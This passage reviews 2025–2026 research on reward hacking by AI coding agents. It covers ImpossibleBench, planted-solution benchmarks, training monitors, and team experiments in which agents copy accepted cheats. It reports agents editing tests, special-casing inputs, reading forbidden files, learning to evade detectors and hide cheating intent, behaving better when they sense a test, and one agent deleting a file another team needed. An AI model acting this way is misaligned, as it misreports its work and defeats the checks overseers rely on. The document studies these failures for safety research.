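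They can also limit how far an optimizer may move from a trusted starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the score's error has a known limit at each distance from that point, then limiting the distance also limits how much the score can overestimate a solution. This limit covers all exploits within that distance, including ones an actual optimizer may not find. It helps little with programs if distance means the number of edits, because deleting one line can disable a whole feature.

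In evolved systems, fixing one exploit has sometimes been enough and has sometimes led to another. In the video game *NERO*, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls because of a flaw in the game's software. The developers fixed the flaw, and the robots then evolved to walk around the walls. Another team used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to prevent this, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often a single fix is enough.

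Arbital warns that if designers had to patch a safety measure until it worked at one level of capability, it will probably fail at a much higher one. The same caution applies to a list of forbidden exploits. Its record covers only the optimizers that people have already run, so anyone who switches to a stronger one has to test the list again.

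## What happens when coding agents are forbidden known exploits

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code, also have to pass tests, and some of their exploits resemble those of repair tools. The agents hard-code an expected answer, add a condition that fits only the test inputs, or change the tests. People try to stop this by telling the agent not to, making it technically impossible, or penalizing it during training.

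These bans affect a coding agent differently than GenProg, where they only remove edits from the search. An agent can read an instruction and obey it, but it can also follow the wording literally and do something the wording doesn't cover. It nearly always has another way to cheat because it can write any code, whereas GenProg copies existing statements. Training also changes the agent, so a penalty may teach it to solve tasks honestly or to cheat in ways that avoid the penalty.

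In many experiments from 2025 and 2026, bans lowered the total rate of cheating. The bans worked best when they covered an exploit's purpose as well as its form, and when the agent had an honest alternative.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takses programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which contains bugs from real projects, and changes the tests so that they contradict the task descriptions. For the withdrawal function, a changed test might expect a balance of 71 after a withdrawal of 30 from 100. A correct program fails this test, so any program that passes has violated the specification. The share of tasks an agent passes is therefore its cheating rate, whatever form the cheating takes.

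This makes the benchmark useful for detecting substitution. It is also a hard case because, as in a repair space without a correct patch, an agent banned from one cheat can only fail or find another.

Each task comes in two versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, and the "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. In all these runs, GPT-5 had instructions not to modify the tests and to stop if a test was wrong.

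The agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, changing how the program compares values, or recording earlier calls so that the same input could give different results. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. A ban on editing tests would therefore affect the two groups very differently.

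### Telling agents not to cheat

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". With the two loosest sets, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. The agents submitted only a function and had no tools for editing files, so they almost certainly cheated in ways the ban did not cover.

The strictest instructions also told the agents not to shape their code around the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as much as 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. The benchmark counts every form of cheating, so these agents had not just switched to another form. The wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

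Part of the effect may come from letting agents stop. In a separate experiment on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, agents could end the run by submitting a phrase to ask for human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tests how precisely an instruction has to name an exploit for agents to avoid it. The study planted a folder with the solution and the tests in each of 89 command-line tasks and logged every access to it. It ran five models with instructions that revealed progressively more about this shortcut. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent used the planted files. The last column pools the published counts.

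| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 36.1 |
| Avoid any vulnerability | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 | 26.0 |
| Avoid a possible information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 | 13.7 |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Do not read this folder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.1 |

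The general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, and more specific instructions lowered it further. But naming the exact folder worked no better overall than forbidding the use of solutions and tests, and it worked worse for Gemini. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the files did not forbid running them. An instruction that forbids only one kind of exploit can leave others open, as can a rule about the form of a patch.

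Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because designers usually don't know which exploits exist. They counted only uses of the planted files. An agent that obeyed the instruction and cheated in some other way would count as honest, so the zeros in the table don't mean all cheating stopped.

A model that rarely cheats in one way may often cheat in another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models, all except Gemini, on ImpossibleBench and on another benchmark of cheating, EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more than the other three models did but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

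### Blocking the exploit

Zhong and colleagues also tried to block cheating by technical means on the SWE-bench tasks. When they hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, because an agent can't easily fit its code to values it has never seen, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

Agents did better on the original tasks when they could read the tests but not change them. This write protection helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It prevented only that exploit, so agents could still special-case the inputs or change how values are compared. Hiding the tests removes information that all these exploits depend on, but a search-based repair tool could not work with all of its tests hidden.

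Alibaba's Qwen Team met a similar problem while preparing training tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that they removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. They then searched the agent's runs for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Five of these relied on material inside the task environment, such as the project history or the visible tests. Runs with any of these five passed less often than the 60.0% average. The most common, overfitting to the visible tests, occurred in 30% of runs, of which 51.6% passed.

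The agent fetched a solution from elsewhere in only 4.3% of runs, but 72.3% of those runs passed. This is just a correlation, and the agent may have used the shortcut more on some kinds of task than on others. Still, it suggests that blocking the known leaks left open another that helped the agent pass.

Many tasks have more than one exploit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used three models to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. It confirmed exploits in 409 tasks (22%) and found that blocking one exploit can leave others open. The models were asked to cheat, so the 22% measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

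The closest parallel to the anti-patterns is a filter described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents worked on open mathematical problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The checker rejected any proof that used one of four forbidden commands. The filter worked as specified, but one agent found a feature of Lean that was not on the list and let it pass without proving anything. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones, and the group soon had "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

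### Penalizing cheats during training

Penalizing a model for cheating during reinforcement learning can change how it acts on later tasks. But someone must first detect the cheating, and a model that still gets reward from it may learn to avoid detection.

The Qwen Team report the strongest result in favour of penalties. They trained a model with a monitor that recorded its commands, file access and edits, and lowered the reward for runs that matched a list of known shortcuts. The table compares its average results on three versions of SWE-bench with those of the same model trained without the monitor.

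| Share of runs | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a recognized shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a recognized shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Used a recognized shortcut, passed or not | 37.8% | 1.3% |

The penalty almost eliminated the shortcuts on the list. The total pass rate fell by about 8 percentage points, but passes without a recognized shortcut rose by 20 points. In both versions, these passes could include cheats the monitor missed, so the gain in honest solutions may be smaller or larger than 20 points.

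After each stage of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of runs to look for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. This probably reduced substitution, but it means the experiment does not show how well the original list would have worked alone.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the total cheating rate. The study applied a flat penalty to detected cheats while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then measured cheating on other programming tasks. As the penalty increased, the total rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of tasks and from 14% to 3% on another. The model also kept improving at its original task. This method requires knowing the true result or whether the model cheated, which designers often don't know outside an experiment.

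Detectors that miss some kinds of cheating can give much worse results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole in the test procedure. Some runs used a language model to judge whether an answer was a cheat, and others used a classifier that read the trained model's internal activity. With either detector, most runs still ended with a model that cheated, because the models learned to produce cheats that the detectors missed.

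Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors that made errors at random. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as the real ones, even though the real ones had been no less accurate before training. When a detector regularly misses certain kinds of cheat, a model can learn to use them, which it can't do when the errors are random.

An answer that compiled and passed earned 3.5 points. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, a cheat earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. These figures imply a penalty of 3 points for being caught (3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8). If the detector caught some form of cheating less than 75% of the time, the model would earn more by using it than by working honestly (3.5 − 0.75 × 3 = 1.25). A list of forbidden forms is especially vulnerable because it never catches a form that is missing from it.

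Detection also gets harder as programs get larger. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheats in finished runs. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one cheat they missed, the program's behaviour contradicted the task, but the agent had presented that behaviour as support for older versions of the program.

Better detectors can help. Wong and colleagues trained a classifier on cheats from three earlier runs of the same kind, and it suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in new ones. In the new runs, however, the model's internal activity still shifted in ways that made the classifier less likely to detect a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that when agents were penalized for reasoning openly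 about cheating, heavily trained ones kept cheating but no longer revealed their intention.

Whether a model switches to another cheat also depends on how often its honest attempts succeed. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models that had permission to change the tests. Their first attempts to change them mostly failed, which had much the same effect as a ban, and the models turned to solving the problems. They seldom succeeded, and after a while they returned to changing the tests in a different way that worked.

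When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them honestly, but the other still went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards training, both models returned to cheating sooner. Wong and colleagues likewise found less cheating when they included easier problems. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse on SWE-bench, where agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that an agent has to understand a program before it can cheat, and that this takes longer for a hard task.

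A model trained to follow a rule may still break it if later training rewards doing so. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to have a certain character, which in one version meant teaching it a set of assigned rules. They then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The character training did not prevent the model from cheating on new tasks, including ones from ImpossibleBench.

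### Rejected cheats as examples

When a rule rejects one of GenProg's edits, the edit has no further effect. A team of agents, however, may keep a record of rejected work that other agents can learn from. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna, on tasks from ImpossibleBench. Every agent had instructions not to change the tests or special-case their inputs, and to report any task it could not complete as specified.

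Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier submissions and see whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same instruction not to use known exploits, but it had almost no effect on agents that had seen a cheat accepted.

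Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions before other agents saw them. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one of these submissions (34%) went on to cheat. Rejecting a cheat led to less cheating than accepting it, but a rejected cheat still showed the next agent how to pass the faulty test.

The label matters because agents seem to treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, though they saw no other agent's work. Among team agents with an empty record and no such message, 4 of 68 cheated. When an accepted cheat came with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the agent, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%.

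Warnings from other agents worked better, but only if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that the test was faulty reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But if the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that future research try removing rejected cheats from the record.

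In these rates, Vaid counted special-casing, adjusting a value to satisfy the faulty test, and editing the tests as cheating, so an agent could not lower its rate by switching among them. But a general formula that fitted the visible tests counted as honest, even if it was wrong for other inputs.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but did not test which part of the training was responsible.

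### Cheating rates at the end of 2026

The best current models cheat much less than others on a broader set of tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

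OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives rates from the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

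The test covers several forms of cheating, so the low rates are evidence that developers can reduce more than one exploit at a time. But it compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show how much of the difference in rates comes from bans.

The tests may also miss some cheating. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by peralice, reported tentative results from another benchmark, made up largely of traps that tempt an agent to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did exploit a weak scoring program on an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it exploits such weaknesses about as often as Opus 5.5, so its improvement was mainly in avoiding recognizable traps.

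In one of the traps, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model cheats less when it detects a test, its rate on a benchmark may understate how often it cheats in real work.
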